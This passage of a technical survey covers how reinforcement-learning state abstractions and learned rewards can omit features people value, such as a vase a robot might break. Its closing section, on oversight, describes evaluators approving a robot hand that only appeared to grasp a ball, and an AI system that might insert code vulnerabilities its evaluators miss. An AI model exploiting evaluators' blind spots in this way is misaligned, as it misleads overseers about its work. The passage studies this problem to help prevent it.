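Other models learn their features separately. Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, worked out the best features for three families of random rewards: reaching a random goal, dense random rewards and scattered sparse ones. The same features were best for all three, assuming the agent stays close to a reference policy. This helps a designer who doesn't know which goals will come up. But human values are not drawn at random, and features that do best on average can still work poorly for a reward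 that depends on one small object.

*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current models handle new rewards. Models that fitted each reward by least squares succeeded between 13.0% and 40.8% of the time on nine navigation and manipulation tasks from the OGBench benchmark. The success rate depended on how the models had learned their features, and forward-backward features did best.

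Least-squares fitting causes part of the problem. If only a few states have a high reward, it mostly fits the many that don't, and may assign the important ones the wrong value. Tu and colleagues start from the least-squares answer and adjust z to raise the fitted rewards of high-reward states above those of all other states, while staying close to the original fit. This raised the average over five kinds of features from 28.7% to 35.1%. Two methods allowed 20 practice episodes per task reached only 20.8% and 27.7%.

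Adding features did not make least squares more reliable. In one maze, its success rate fell from 74.3% with 50 features to 9.2% with 500, while the adjusted method's stayed between about 80% and 88% with every number of features tested. A larger span helps only if the model learns useful features and finds the right weights.

A rare penalty poses the same problem as a rare goal. If 1% of vases are intact, getting the penalty wrong adds little to the least-squares error. The adjustment could help, because it acts most strongly on low-reward states whose fitted reward is too high, which would include breaking a vase. But it puts an ordinary step worth 0 in the same low group as a breakage worth −4, and it can't supply a feature that the model never learned. The OGBench scores measure success at reaching goals and moving objects, so they don't show how these models would handle a side effect.

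### One model of the dynamics, one abstraction per task

Another option is to keep a detailed model of the environment and compress it separately for each task. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, causal bisimulation modelling. It learns a model of which variables influence which others and shares that model across all tasks in the environment. For each task, it finds the variables that directly affect the reward and gives the policy only those variables and their causal ancestors. Because the ancestors are kept, the resulting abstraction is a bisimulation for that task's reward.

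To test a variable, the method predicts the reward with and without it. If leaving the variable out makes the prediction worse by more than a set threshold, the variable counts as a cause.

The researchers tested this method on a simulated robot arm with several blocks and 40 extra variables irrelevant to every task. The arm succeeded at stacking blocks 74% of the time with this method, 41% with causal dynamics learning, which keeps everything the agent can control, and 31% with no abstraction. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant variables with noise, this method's success rate stayed at 74% and the other two rates fell to zero.

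The stacking abstraction left out two other movable blocks that the arm could have knocked over. This was correct for the benchmark, but if one of those blocks had been a vase, the policy would have had no information about it. The shared model still contained both blocks. If the owner of such a robot supplied R_H, the method would have to relearn only the reward. Once the learned reward depended on the vase, the method would return the vase to the policy's inputs, and the shared model would already predict how vases break. This weakens the fourth premise of the argument against merging, because the robot has learned the shared model as well as the compressed policy.

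The method starts from a list of variables, so it can keep the vase only if someone has included it. The researchers leave camera images to future work. The threshold also applies to how much a variable helps to predict the reward, not to how much is at stake. If 1% of vases are intact, knowing the vase's condition adds at most 0.08 bits of information about the reward for the short route. This is true whether the penalty is 5 or 5,000, so a threshold above 0.08 bits would drop the vase in either case.

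### Listing outcomes

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) was posted in April 2026 but reports work from 2018 to 2021. It starts with a list of outcomes, events that could matter for reward. In its example, the outcomes are stepping on a green tile and stepping on a red one. Each task gives the outcomes weights, and the reward is the weighted sum. One task weights green at 10 and red at −10, and another weights them at 10 and −1.

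Two states are outcome equivalent if every possible sequence of actions leads to the same expected sequence of outcomes from both. This definition does not use the weights. In the vase example, listing only "enters G" produces three blocks, and adding "vase breaks" produces four, whatever its weight.

That weight can be zero. Vereecken and colleagues allow outcomes that don't affect the current reward, such as bumping into a wall. A designer could therefore train the robot on exactly R and still have an abstraction that distinguishes an intact vase from a broken one at A. This suits a designer who suspects that something matters but can't yet say how much.

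Their main theorem is that a policy that is optimal on the blocks of one task is also optimal in every state of a second task that falls into one of those blocks. Both tasks must use the same weights and be "plannable", meaning that a fixed sequence of actions can do as well as a policy that reacts to what happens. All deterministic tasks are plannable.

The guarantee can fail when transitions are random. In the paper's counterexample, the agent lands in one of two states at random. It can always earn 2 by checking which state it is in, but any fixed plan earns 1 on average. Outcome equivalence is defined only by the results of fixed plans, so it merges the starting state with one where no agent can earn more than 1. An agent that reuses a policy may then earn only 1. Checking for a vase before choosing a route also means acting on what the agent observes, so the guarantee doesn't apply in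 a house where vases come and go at random.

To see how much the method compresses, the researchers generated all 660 tasks of a certain type on a six-cell grid, with reaching the goal as the only outcome. Comparing 4,096 six-step action sequences reduced 2,544 states to 370 blocks. Three-step sequences gave 217 blocks but lost information that the best policy may need. For example, if a robot had to choose its corridor four steps before reaching a vase, a three-step comparison would not give it the information it needs to choose.

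### Penalties for losing other options

Extra rewards can also go into the training reward itself. Attainable utility preservation, the method that Turner and colleagues tested, penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. Given a set of auxiliary rewards with optimal Q-values Q_i, the agent trains on

R(s, a) − λ × the average over i of | Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, wait) |

where "wait" means doing nothing and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

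Suppose the vase robot can wait, and has one auxiliary reward that gives 0.1 for every step that ends with the vase intact. While the vase is intact, the robot could get 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 from this reward. Waiting and the long route both preserve that, but breaking the vase reduces it to 0. With λ = 0.2, taking the short route and breaking the vase is worth 0.8, less than the 0.9 for the long route. If the vase is already broken, the short route incurs no penalty, so the robot takes it. The robot behaves as R_H requires without being given R_H.

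However, an auxiliary reward that gives 0.1 for every step that ends with the vase *broken* favours breaking it. The penalty for going round the vase is 0.9λ, because the agent gives up the chance to break it later, while the penalty for breaking it now is only 0.1λ.

Future-task penalties, a closely related method, reduce the agent's reward when it can no longer complete tasks that someone might set later, such as "Bring me flowers in the vase." They usually compare what the agent can still do with what it could have done if it had stayed idle.

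#### What the SafeLife agents were able to notice

Turner and colleagues ran their tests in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread. The agent earns reward for creating or removing cells of certain colours. Disturbing green cells is a side effect that does not change the reward. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced the game, had said that penalties for side effects needed more research before they could work in environments this large.

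Random rewards over the raw screen would have been too hard to learn from, so the researchers built a single auxiliary reward from compressed frames. The agent first acted at random and collected 100,000 frames. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, to reduce each frame to one number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. The table compares the resulting agents with ones trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

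| Task | Reward earned | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create cells, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Create cells, with random spawning | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |

These are large reductions for a method that had no information about green cells. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in their training environments, and couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one.

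The autoencoder learned from images, not from reward, so its one number could vary with the green cells. If the researchers had taken the number from an encoder trained only to predict value, destroying those cells might not have raised the penalty. Suppose that encoder merged states exactly as a bisimulation for the task reward does. Wherever green cells had no effect on the task, two scenes that differed only in those cells would have had the same code now and the same codes later. Their auxiliary Q-values would therefore have been the same, and destroying the cells would have added nothing to the penalty.

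Learning from images doesn't fully solve the problem either. An autoencoder reduces its error most by reproducing whatever takes up most of the image, so a single-number encoding may track a screen full of green cells but omit a vase in the corner of a room.

### Choosing the set

All these methods can protect only what the set of rewards, features or outcomes already covers. A designer who includes everything to avoid choosing can lose all the compression. With a separate reward for each of twenty yes-or-no facts, multi-reward bisimulation keeps all 1,048,576 states apart, and an exact forward-backward representation would need at least that many dimensions for each action.

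Any smaller set of rewards leaves something out. For example, a reward for keeping a vase unbroken gives an agent no reason to protect the letter its owner tucked underneath.

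## Abstractions learned without a reward

A designer who doesn't want to choose a set of rewards can train a reward-agnostic abstraction, which learns from observations and actions alone. The training reward then can't cause it to leave out the vase, but the encoder still has limited capacity, and what it keeps depends on the training loss. Four families of methods use different losses, and each tends to leave out different information.

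### Reconstructing the observation

An autoencoder, such as the one in the SafeLife tests, learns to rebuild images from short codes. Its loss is usually the squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, summed over all pixels. If the code is large enough, it keeps everything in the image. Allen, Parikh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count this as a fault because they think an abstraction should discard as much as it safely can. But for an owner who may change the reward later, keeping everything is the main advantage of an autoencoder.

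When the code is too small to hold everything, it keeps whatever changes the most pixels by the largest amount. Suppose an image has 64 × 64 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. Breaking the vase changes 16 pixels by 1 each, and a cloud blocking the sunlight from a window changes 1,024 pixels by 0.2 each. If the vase is intact half the time and the cloud is present half the time, a decoder with no information about the vase does best by outputting the midpoint for its pixels, which gives a squared error of 16 × 0.5² = 4. With no information about the cloud, the error is 1,024 × 0.1² = 10.24. An encoder with room for one yes-or-no fact will therefore store whether the cloud is present. If only 1% of vases are intact, the average error from leaving out the vase falls to about 0.16.

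Researchers have seen this in trained agents for years. *Dreaming* (2020) calls it "object vanishing" and gives the same explanation. *MuDreamer* (2024) reports it for the ball in Cup Catch, a task where the agent must catch the ball in a cup. The same paper replaced the plain backgrounds of several control tasks with videos of cars. DreamerV3, a well-known agent that learns by reconstruction, reproduced details of the traffic but lost the agent's body.

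Video models have similar trouble. In *IntPhys 2* (2025), a model called Cosmos stopped reconstructing a ball after a few frames, although the ball was still in view. The ball's small size may be the reason, but the paper calls this speculation. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) tested, at two-frame intervals, whether video models still represent balls of different sizes that have gone out of sight. For VideoMAE, which learns by filling in missing pixels, the estimated probability that a 32-pixel ball was present went from 1.00 to 0.93 to 0.13 and then to zero. The estimate started at 0.40 for a 16-pixel ball and was zero throughout for smaller balls.

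V-JEPA 2 predicts features instead of pixels, but this alone did not solve the problem. Its score fell from 0.83 at the first step to 0.05 at the next. With masks that covered only part of the clip's duration, its score stayed at 0.73 or above for all six steps. So what a model retains about a hidden object also depends on which parts of the video it has to fill in.

One remedy is to filter the image before encoding it. *TaskSense* (2026) does this because reconstruction works badly when the relevant objects occupy a small part of a cluttered scene. Its filter keeps what is relevant to the task, so if a robot's task is to deliver boxes, the filter could remove the vase before the image reaches the encoder.

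### Predicting the next code

Latent self-prediction, which MR.Q combines with reward prediction, drops the decoder and trains a second network to predict the next code from the current one. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the loss in a simple form, where the encoder φ also receives the action and f is the predictor:

loss = | f(φ(s, a)) − φ(s′, a′) |²

Any feature that f can't predict adds to this loss, so training pushes the encoder to drop random flicker. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) tested this by adding random numbers to the states of simulated robots. With more random numbers, performance fell much faster for agents trained to predict the next observation than for agents trained to predict their own next code. With 128 added numbers, every method did badly on a four-legged robot called Ant.

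*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that the loss has a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every observation the same code. The encoder then predicts its next code perfectly but is useless. Designers therefore add safeguards. LeWorldModel, for example, spreads the codes out by pushing them towards a bell-shaped distribution. But such safeguards only ensure that the codes vary, and Zhu warns that the codes may still preserve features that are easy to predict and lose ones that matter for decisions.

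A stronger version measures how much information the codes carry about each other. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, call it forward information:

forward information = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A)

H is entropy, Z and Z′ are the current and next codes, and A is the action. The first term is the uncertainty about the next code, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the current code and action are known. An encoder that gives every state the same code scores zero. Rakelly and colleagues prove that an encoder with the highest possible score keeps enough information to act optimally under every reward that depends only on the state. The proof assumes models of unlimited accuracy and data from all states.

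An encoder with limited room can't keep every feature, and forward information measures each feature's importance in bits. Suppose the vase robot leaves A by each of two routes half the time, and half the vases are intact. A code for location alone scores 1 bit, and adding the vase raises this to 1.5. If 1% of vases are intact, the vase adds only 0.04 bits. A wall clock that shows one of twelve hours, all equally common, adds about 3.6 bits because its next reading is perfectly predictable. The encoder would therefore score higher by keeping the clock than by keeping the vase.

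The measure needs to include the action. Rakelly and colleagues also study a version that leaves it out and measures only how well one code predicts the next. In a four-state example, an encoder can get the best score under this version while merging two states that need opposite actions, and an agent using the merged states earns half the optimal return.

Self-prediction can also mislead an agent that is choosing between abstractions. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) considers an agent that scores each candidate abstraction by how well the abstraction predicts its own labels. A coarse candidate that merges states with different best actions can score higher than the correct one. The agent then uses the coarse abstraction to choose actions, and the labels it collects never contradict that abstraction, so its losses grow in proportion to the number of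 episodes.

An alternative is to score every candidate abstraction by how well it predicts value. This works even if the reward function changes before each episode, as long as at least one candidate supports all the reward functions. The agent has to recompute the reward for each stored transition after every change, so it must keep the original states.

In practice, the effect of self-prediction varies. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* used it alongside a reward and found it crucial in some environments and harmful in others.

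### Predicting the agent's action

An inverse dynamics model is trained to predict the action taken between two consecutive observations. Clouds and passing cars don't help it identify the action, so its encoder can leave them out of the code. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025) contrasts this with reconstruction, which forces the code to account for every changing pixel, including background video. In a simplified linear model, *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) found that action labels for 1% of the data were enough to steer the code away from outside noise.

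This approach can leave out things the agent controls, although researchers often describe it as keeping what the agent can control. In the vase example, the robot breaks the vase, but the encoder doesn't have to record the vase because the robot's location is enough to identify its action. If the robot moves from A to G, it took the short route, and if it moves from A to B, it took the long one. The vase would matter to this loss only if two actions differed solely in what happened to it, such as two equally fast routes to G, one of which breaks the vase.

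#### Markov state abstractions

Allen and colleagues show that predicting actions is not enough for another reason. In their example, an abstraction merges two states into one block, although the same action has different results in each. An agent that looks only at the current block can predict the result half the time, while one that also remembers the previous step can be certain. Yet any two consecutive blocks are enough to identify the action the agent took.

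They call an abstraction Markov if the agent's history never helps it guess which of the merged states it is in. Two conditions together guarantee this, for every policy that acts on blocks:

1. Two consecutive blocks give the same probabilities for the action as the two underlying states do.
2. Learning the previous block z changes the probability of every state s′ in the next block z′ by the same factor: P(s′ | z) / P(s′) = P(z′ | z) / P(z′).

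The map φ, which keeps only the robot's location, meets the condition on actions but not the one on probabilities. Suppose the vase starts intact with probability 0.5 and the robot picks its route at random. After two steps the robot is always at G, and the vase is intact with probability 0.25. But that probability is 0.5 if the previous block was B, because the robot took the long route, and 0 if it was G, because the robot took the short route. Since the probability depends on the previous block, φ is not a Markov abstraction in this sense, although it is a bisimulation for R.

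This protection depends on varied behaviour. If the robot always takes the same route, its history gives no information about the vase, and φ satisfies both conditions. The abstraction can also lose features that neither affect the robot nor depend on it. If a resident's distress is such a feature, no sequence of locations gives information about it, and both conditions hold without it. The abstract reward for an action then averages over distressed and calm moments.

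The training loss is stricter than the conditions. One part of it trains the prediction of actions, and the other trains a classifier to distinguish real pairs of consecutive observations from shuffled ones. A resident who is distressed in one frame is probably still distressed in the next. Information about distress therefore helps the classifier, so the loss somewhat favors an encoder that keeps it.

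Allen and colleagues first tested the method on a six-by-six grid that the agent saw only as noisy images. The agent explored at random without reward, and the researchers then froze the encoder and introduced a navigation task. The agent learned as fast from the encoder's codes as from the true coordinates, and faster than from codes trained on pixel prediction or reconstruction. Training the encoder only to predict actions worked equally well here. In control tasks from camera images, they trained the encoder first without reward and then alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. Compared with a strong existing method, the agent learned faster in four tasks and slower in one.

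*StarWM* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar pair of signals to decide which parts of an image to reconstruct. It trains an attention map by predicting actions and matching consecutive frames. The decoder then uses the planning code to rebuild the areas the map selects. A separate code, not used in planning, handles the background. The test environment shows a coloured shape on top of random video. Actions change its colour, shape and size, but its position is random at every step.

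After 15 imagined steps, StarWM's codes still held all three controllable properties almost perfectly, while DreamerV3's had lost the shape. StarWM discarded most of the information about the object's random position, which DreamerV3 recorded accurately, but it kept the position when the object followed a predictable path. A variant that also predicts reward was better at tracking objects that matter to the task but move passively, which suggests that training signals other than reward can miss such objects.

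### Sorting variables by cause

Causal dynamics learning asks more directly what an agent can affect. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, start with a list of state variables and learn which ones influence which others. They then sort the list into three groups:

- Controllable variables are those that actions affect, directly or through other variables.
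- Action-relevant variables are outside the agent's control but influence controllable ones.
- Action-irrelevant variables are all the rest, and the abstraction leaves them out.

Their example is a robot in a room with two doors and a clock. They also mention an obstacle that may block door A, and the table includes this obstacle.

| Variable | Type | Bisimulation for opening door A | Causal dynamics learning |
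|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | Controllable | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Door B | Controllable | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Obstacle | Action-relevant | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Clock | Action-irrelevant | Drops it | Drops it |

Without the obstacle, the room has 48 states if each of the two doors is open or closed and the clock shows one of twelve hours. Bisimulation reduces these to two states, and causal dynamics learning reduces them to four. If the owner later wants door B open, the two-state abstraction has to be relearned, while the four-state one needs only the new reward.

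This approach also keeps the vase, since the robot's actions can break it. It can even keep the owner's distress about the broken vase, which a bisimulation for R drops. Both results require that somebody listed the vase and the owner as variables.

#### Finding the causes

The method finds causal links with the same kind of threshold test that causal bisimulation modelling applies to rewards, but it predicts each variable's next value instead of the reward. It tests the influence of actions in the same way. Wang and colleagues prove that one test per pair of variables is enough if the agent observes the full state and each variable changes independently of the others, given the present. Camera pixels don't meet these conditions, and the researchers leave images to future work.

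Here too, the threshold can hide rare events. If 1% of vases are intact and the robot chooses its route at random, knowing the action adds at most 0.01 bits of information about the vase's next condition, and less when the steps at B and G are included in the average. With a threshold of 0.01, which Wang and colleagues used in some tests, the method could miss the robot's effect on vases. The abstraction would then drop the vase if nothing controllable depended on it.

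Better exploration can make the learned causal links more accurate. The researchers reward a data-collecting agent for reaching situations where a model that uses every variable predicts better than the current causal model, because the causal model may be missing a link there. In the robot-arm environment, this raised accuracy to 90.2%, from 89.1% with random skills. The causal model was still wrong about roughly 54 of the 552 (23 × 24) possible links.

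#### Results on unseen states

Wang and colleagues compared their method with dense models, which predict each variable from all the others. A dense model may use the clock to predict door A, so its prediction can fail at an hour that wasn't in its training data. In one test environment, an action changes the colour of one of ten objects, and the change spreads to others through hidden causal links. In the other, a robot arm works at a table with a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that drifts at random and three markers the arm can't touch.

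All the models predicted well in familiar states. The researchers then gave the objects or markers positions outside the training data and measured how accurately the models predicted the other variables. The accuracy of dense models fell by 60% to 90% in some of the more complex environments, while the accuracy of the causal model barely changed.

They then froze the dynamics models and introduced rewards for new tasks, such as lifting the cube or stacking it. The agent with the causal abstraction learned these tasks with the least data and handled unfamiliar states best. Keeping every controllable variable still has a drawback, as the later work on causal bisimulation modelling showed with extra movable blocks. In a third environment, five objects push one another around a small grid. Every variable is controllable and depends on all the others, so the abstraction can't leave anything out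 and the method has no advantage.

### When the right action depends on something uncontrollable

Dropping a feature the agent can't influence is sometimes harmless, even if people care about it a lot. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 for each hour it vacuums, and the intended reward subtracts 2 for each hour the resident is distressed. If the robot has no effect on the distress, the subtraction is the same for every policy, so the robot can ignore the distress and still choose the best policy.

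That changes if the distress affects which action is right. Suppose vacuuming is worth 1 an hour when the resident is calm and −4 when the resident is distressed and wants quiet, while waiting is always worth 0. Suppose also that vacuuming doesn't affect how long the distress lasts. If the resident is distressed for a share p of the time, vacuuming is worth 1 − 5p on average to a robot that can't detect the distress. When p is 10%, that robot always vacuums and averages 0.5 an hour. A robot that could detect the distress and wait would average 0.9.

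Causal dynamics learning would drop the distress here, because the distress neither responds to the robot nor affects anything the robot can change. The method could keep it if the noise made the distress worse, or if a distressed resident stood in the robot's way. It could also keep distress that the robot could relieve, but only if the training data include attempts to help.

Wang and colleagues give a similar case, a reward for opening door A only when the clock shows one o'clock. They concede that if an abstraction must serve every possible reward, "no state variable can be omitted", and they restrict their claim to rewards that depend only on the variables their abstraction keeps. They expect other rewards to be relatively uncommon in practice. That seems reasonable for stacking cubes, but it is doubtful around people, because the right time to do something often depends on whether someone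 is asleep, busy or upset.

Rakelly and colleagues prove that inverse dynamics still has this problem even if the encoder must also predict the immediate reward. The encoder can still merge two states that give the same reward now, even when the same action leads from them to different rewards later. Their introduction gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't navigate safely if its representation leaves out the colour of the stoplight ahead.

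### Which errors count

Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, makes the choice behind each of these methods explicit. It looks for the code that uses the fewest bits for a given amount of error. Rosas applies it to abstractions. Leaving out the terms for actions, the quantity to minimise is

bits kept about the state + β × average error

A larger β gives a finer abstraction. Using the formula first requires defining the error, which Rosas lists as the starting point. In that work the error is a bisimulation distance, so it comes from reward. On three standard test problems, the resulting abstractions reached optimal performance with an effective number of state-action pairs that was 13% to 32% of the original number. Exact MDP homomorphisms needed 20% to 95%. The reductions were possible because errors that didn't affect the task counted little or not at all.

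What an encoder stores depends on how error is measured. In the image with the vase and the sunlight, an encoder that minimises pixel error stores the sunlight. If errors count only when they change R, storing either the sunlight or the vase's condition doesn't reduce the error. Under R_H, ignoring the sunlight still adds no error, but if half the vases are intact, merging the vase's two conditions at A puts the reward for the short route off by 2.5 in both, so the code keeps the vase's condition.

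Removing the reward therefore doesn't make an abstraction neutral. As Zhang and colleagues write in *StarWM*, "What counts as relevant depends on the chosen objective." Reconstruction gives more weight to things that fill more pixels, self-prediction favours what is predictable, and inverse dynamics counts only errors that confuse one action with another. Causal dynamics learning ignores errors about things beyond the agent's reach. None of these measures was designed around what people value, though some will match it better than others in a particular setting.

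### Rewards that arrive after training

The most direct test of a reward-agnostic abstraction is to introduce a new reward after training, as research on zero-shot reinforcement learning routinely does. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes methods that use no reward in training from "pseudo reward-free" ones, which train on an arbitrary set of random rewards in the hope that it covers the later ones. *TD-JEPA* (2025) belongs to the reward-free group and uses self-prediction over many steps to jointly train a state encoder and a task encoder.

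*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites experiments on standard tasks in which forward-backward representations reached about 80% of the performance of leading methods trained on each task until they stopped improving. Echchahed and Castro say that these representations do better than successor features across a wider range of settings. The standard tasks mostly involve moving a simulated body in a certain way, and the body is the main thing in the data.

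Comparisons on cluttered scenes are less direct. Zhang and colleagues tested *StarWM* on control tasks with video backgrounds. The version whose attention learns without reward did best when the background showed random frames, but the version that adds reward prediction did best over all backgrounds combined. But each agent learned its behaviour from the same reward used to score it, so the comparison shows how well the agents resist distraction, not how ready they are for a new reward.

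How an agent explores also affects what it can do with later rewards. Kandemir and Çelikok compare agents that explore to reduce uncertainty about one reward's value with agents that explore to learn about transitions in general. When an adversary picks each new reward after seeing the agent's data, the value-driven agent's losses can grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes, while a suitably scaled information-driven agent's losses grow roughly with the square root of that number. Exploring for information has no such advantage when the reward is fixed. These results assume the abstraction already supports every reward the adversary can choose.

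The grid experiments by Allen and colleagues and the robot arm experiments by Wang and colleagues come closest to correcting a reward, since both groups froze what the agent had learned before introducing a task. In both cases, the new reward depended only on features the method was designed to keep. A harder test would reward the arm for lifting the cube only while one of the markers is in a certain corner of the table. The causal abstraction leaves out the markers, so an arm relying on it could not learn when to lift, however long it trained.

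## Letting people decide which distinctions to keep

A designer can also ask people which differences matter, instead of hoping that a training loss will capture them. People simplify the world too, so their answers depend on how they divide it up.

### How people divide up possibilities

Someone planning tomorrow might ask "Should I work or relax?" or "Should I stay in or go out?" The two questions group the same possible days differently. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz (2024) argues that human values lie partly in these groupings, not only in the rewards people attach to outcomes.

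The main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She explicitly rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy, while another person might ask whether to have something spicy. The question she starts from affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent about the rule, since in one sense she no longer cares about it but in another she still does.

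A simpler explanation is that a state space only reflects values held elsewhere. Aronowitz accepts this for some artificial agents, such as a robot built to walk through hedge mazes. Its designer fixes the reward first and then picks a state space that serves it and needs little computation. An observer could guess the robot's purpose from its states, since a robot that trims hedges has to represent their height, but the states contain no values beyond those in the reward. Likewise, the blocks that partition refinement computes from R contain no values beyond those in R.

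People's groupings have other causes, including language and upbringing. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to mark a new event when the direction of motion changed, which is also where French tends to use a new verb. This is good evidence that people don't derive all their distinctions from their current goals, but weaker evidence that the distinctions are values. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether values people have abandoned still affect how they divide up possibilities, and one could describe Masha's question as a mere habit.

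The practical problem is the same under either description. Aronowitz also describes Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. He sorts the windows into single-pane and double-pane, although he knows that a visible coating does more to protect birds. Because his categories don't separate coated windows from uncoated ones, he may buy one that is dangerous to birds. If a designer asked Hamza to score single-pane and double-pane windows, the resulting reward would leave out the coating. Copying people's categories can also copy their blind spots, such as a group's habit of ignoring the circumstances of people outside it.

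### What people notice while planning

Ho and colleagues (2022) modelled how a person with limited attention would simplify a problem. They call a simplified picture of the problem a construal. Aronowitz gives their measure of its worth, which in words is

value of a construal = expected return of the best plan made with it − cost of using it

Suppose a person with the intended reward R_H walks from A to G, and 1% of the vases are intact. A construal that includes the vase leads to an average return of 0.999, because the person takes the long route only when the vase is intact. A construal without it leads to 0.95, because the person always takes the short route. Including the vase therefore raises the average return by 0.049. If the effort of keeping track of the vase outweighs that gain, the best construal leaves it out, even though the person minds breaking vases. Under R, including the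 vase doesn't raise the return at all, so any effort is enough to exclude it.

Ho and colleagues tested the model with mazes on a screen. People's awareness and memory of the obstacles varied much as the model predicted, and were better for obstacles that mattered to the route. In *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026) reanalysed those data and ran a new experiment with eye tracking. They found that an obstacle's location matters too. In one data set, awareness of an obstacle rose with awareness of its two nearest neighbours (regression coefficients of 0.26 and 0.29) and fell with awareness of the two furthest ones (−0.13 each). This pattern held for both relevant and irrelevant obstacles. People's reports also matched the model more closely when most of the relevant obstacles were on one side of the maze.

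So what people notice during a task depends on what the task needs and on where things are. An owner who has just guided a robot through ten deliveries might list doors, boxes and furniture as what mattered but omit a vase they would be very upset to lose. The maze experiments don't measure this directly, because participants had no reason to care about the obstacles outside the maze. But the experiments still give designers a reason to also ask people at other times what matters to them, and to show them outcomes that the task would not bring to mind.

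### Feedback from people who miss things

Feedback is hard to interpret if the person giving it has misunderstood what happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched a video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If we know that the evaluator thought the hand was holding the ball, the approval is evidence that holding the ball is good.

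Their model describes each trajectory ξ, a full record of states and actions, by how strongly it shows each feature that the evaluator cares about. The ontology λ(ξ) lists the true strengths. The belief function ε(o) lists the strengths that the evaluator believes in after seeing an observation o. If w lists how much the evaluator values each feature, then

true value of ξ = w · λ(ξ)

feedback on o = w · ε(o)

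For now, suppose the designer knows λ, ε and the feedback, and has to work out the true values. A model is called complete if the feedback leaves only one possible set of true values. A model is complete if every λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the lists ε(o).

One of their examples concerns code, with security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity as the features. An evaluator sees four pieces of code and believes that none has a vulnerability, although one does. The feedback then fits any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one, so an AI system trained on the inferred values might add them on purpose. Adding a fifth piece with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem. Suppose the evaluator gives a score of 2 to the piece with the missed vulnerability, believing that validity is its only feature, and −8 to a valid piece with a vulnerability they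 noticed. Validity is then worth 2 and a vulnerability −10, so the designer can correct the first score to −8. The evaluator can make mistakes, as long as the designer can model them and the evaluator notices each kind of problem at least sometimes.

#### Coverage

Nobody can write down an evaluator's features exactly, so the designer has to use a substitute model with its own lists, λ̂ and ε̂. The substitute covers the evaluator's model if, for every w that the evaluator might have, there are weights ŵ such that

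ŵ · λ̂(ξ) = w · λ(ξ) for every trajectory ξ

ŵ · ε̂(o) = w · ε(o) for every observation o

Lang and Forré prove that if a substitute is complete and covers the evaluator's model, any allowed ŵ that reproduces the feedback also gives the true value of every trajectory. One way to guarantee coverage is a linear ontology translation. This is a linear map Ψ that turns the substitute's features into the evaluator's, so that Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ), and does the same for beliefs, so that Ψ(ε̂(o)) = ε(o).

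They work through a two-by-two grid with a movable hand and a fixed button. The hand can move or press, and pressing is worth 1 if the hand is on the button. The evaluator watches from below, so they see the hand's column but not its row. The evaluator also thinks of rotated and mirrored scenes as the same, which leaves three kinds of scene, with the hand on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite.

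Each episode starts with the hand and button diagonally opposite. If the evaluator sees three presses and no moves, every press happened in that position, so the feedback reveals the value of a diagonal press. If one unseen move comes before two presses, the hand may have ended up next to the button. Because the value of a diagonal press is already known, the feedback reveals the value of a press from the neighbouring cell. An episode in which the hand moves into the button's column then reveals the value of pressing the button itself.

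The designer's substitute treats all 16 arrangements of hand and button as different but requires rotated and mirrored scenes to have the same reward. This substitute is complete and covers the evaluator's model. Without the requirement, it would not be complete, because the designer could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one scene and subtract 1 in its upside-down image without changing the feedback. The two scenes look identical from below.

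A substitute can therefore make more distinctions than the evaluator does, if extra assumptions or feedback make up for them, but it can't leave out a distinction where the evaluator's values differ. If λ̂ comes from the vase robot's three blocks, a short trip past an intact vase has the same list of features as a short trip past a broken one. The owner values these trips at −4 and 1, but every ŵ gives them the same value. Coverage fails, and no translation exists, because Ψ can't turn one list into two.

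If the owner saw the vase break, the learned reward can't fit both scores, −4 and 1, and the resulting error shows that there is a problem. If the camera angle hid the vase, the owner gives both trips a score of 1. The learned reward then fits the scores perfectly, and it scores a trip that breaks the vase as highly as one that doesn't.

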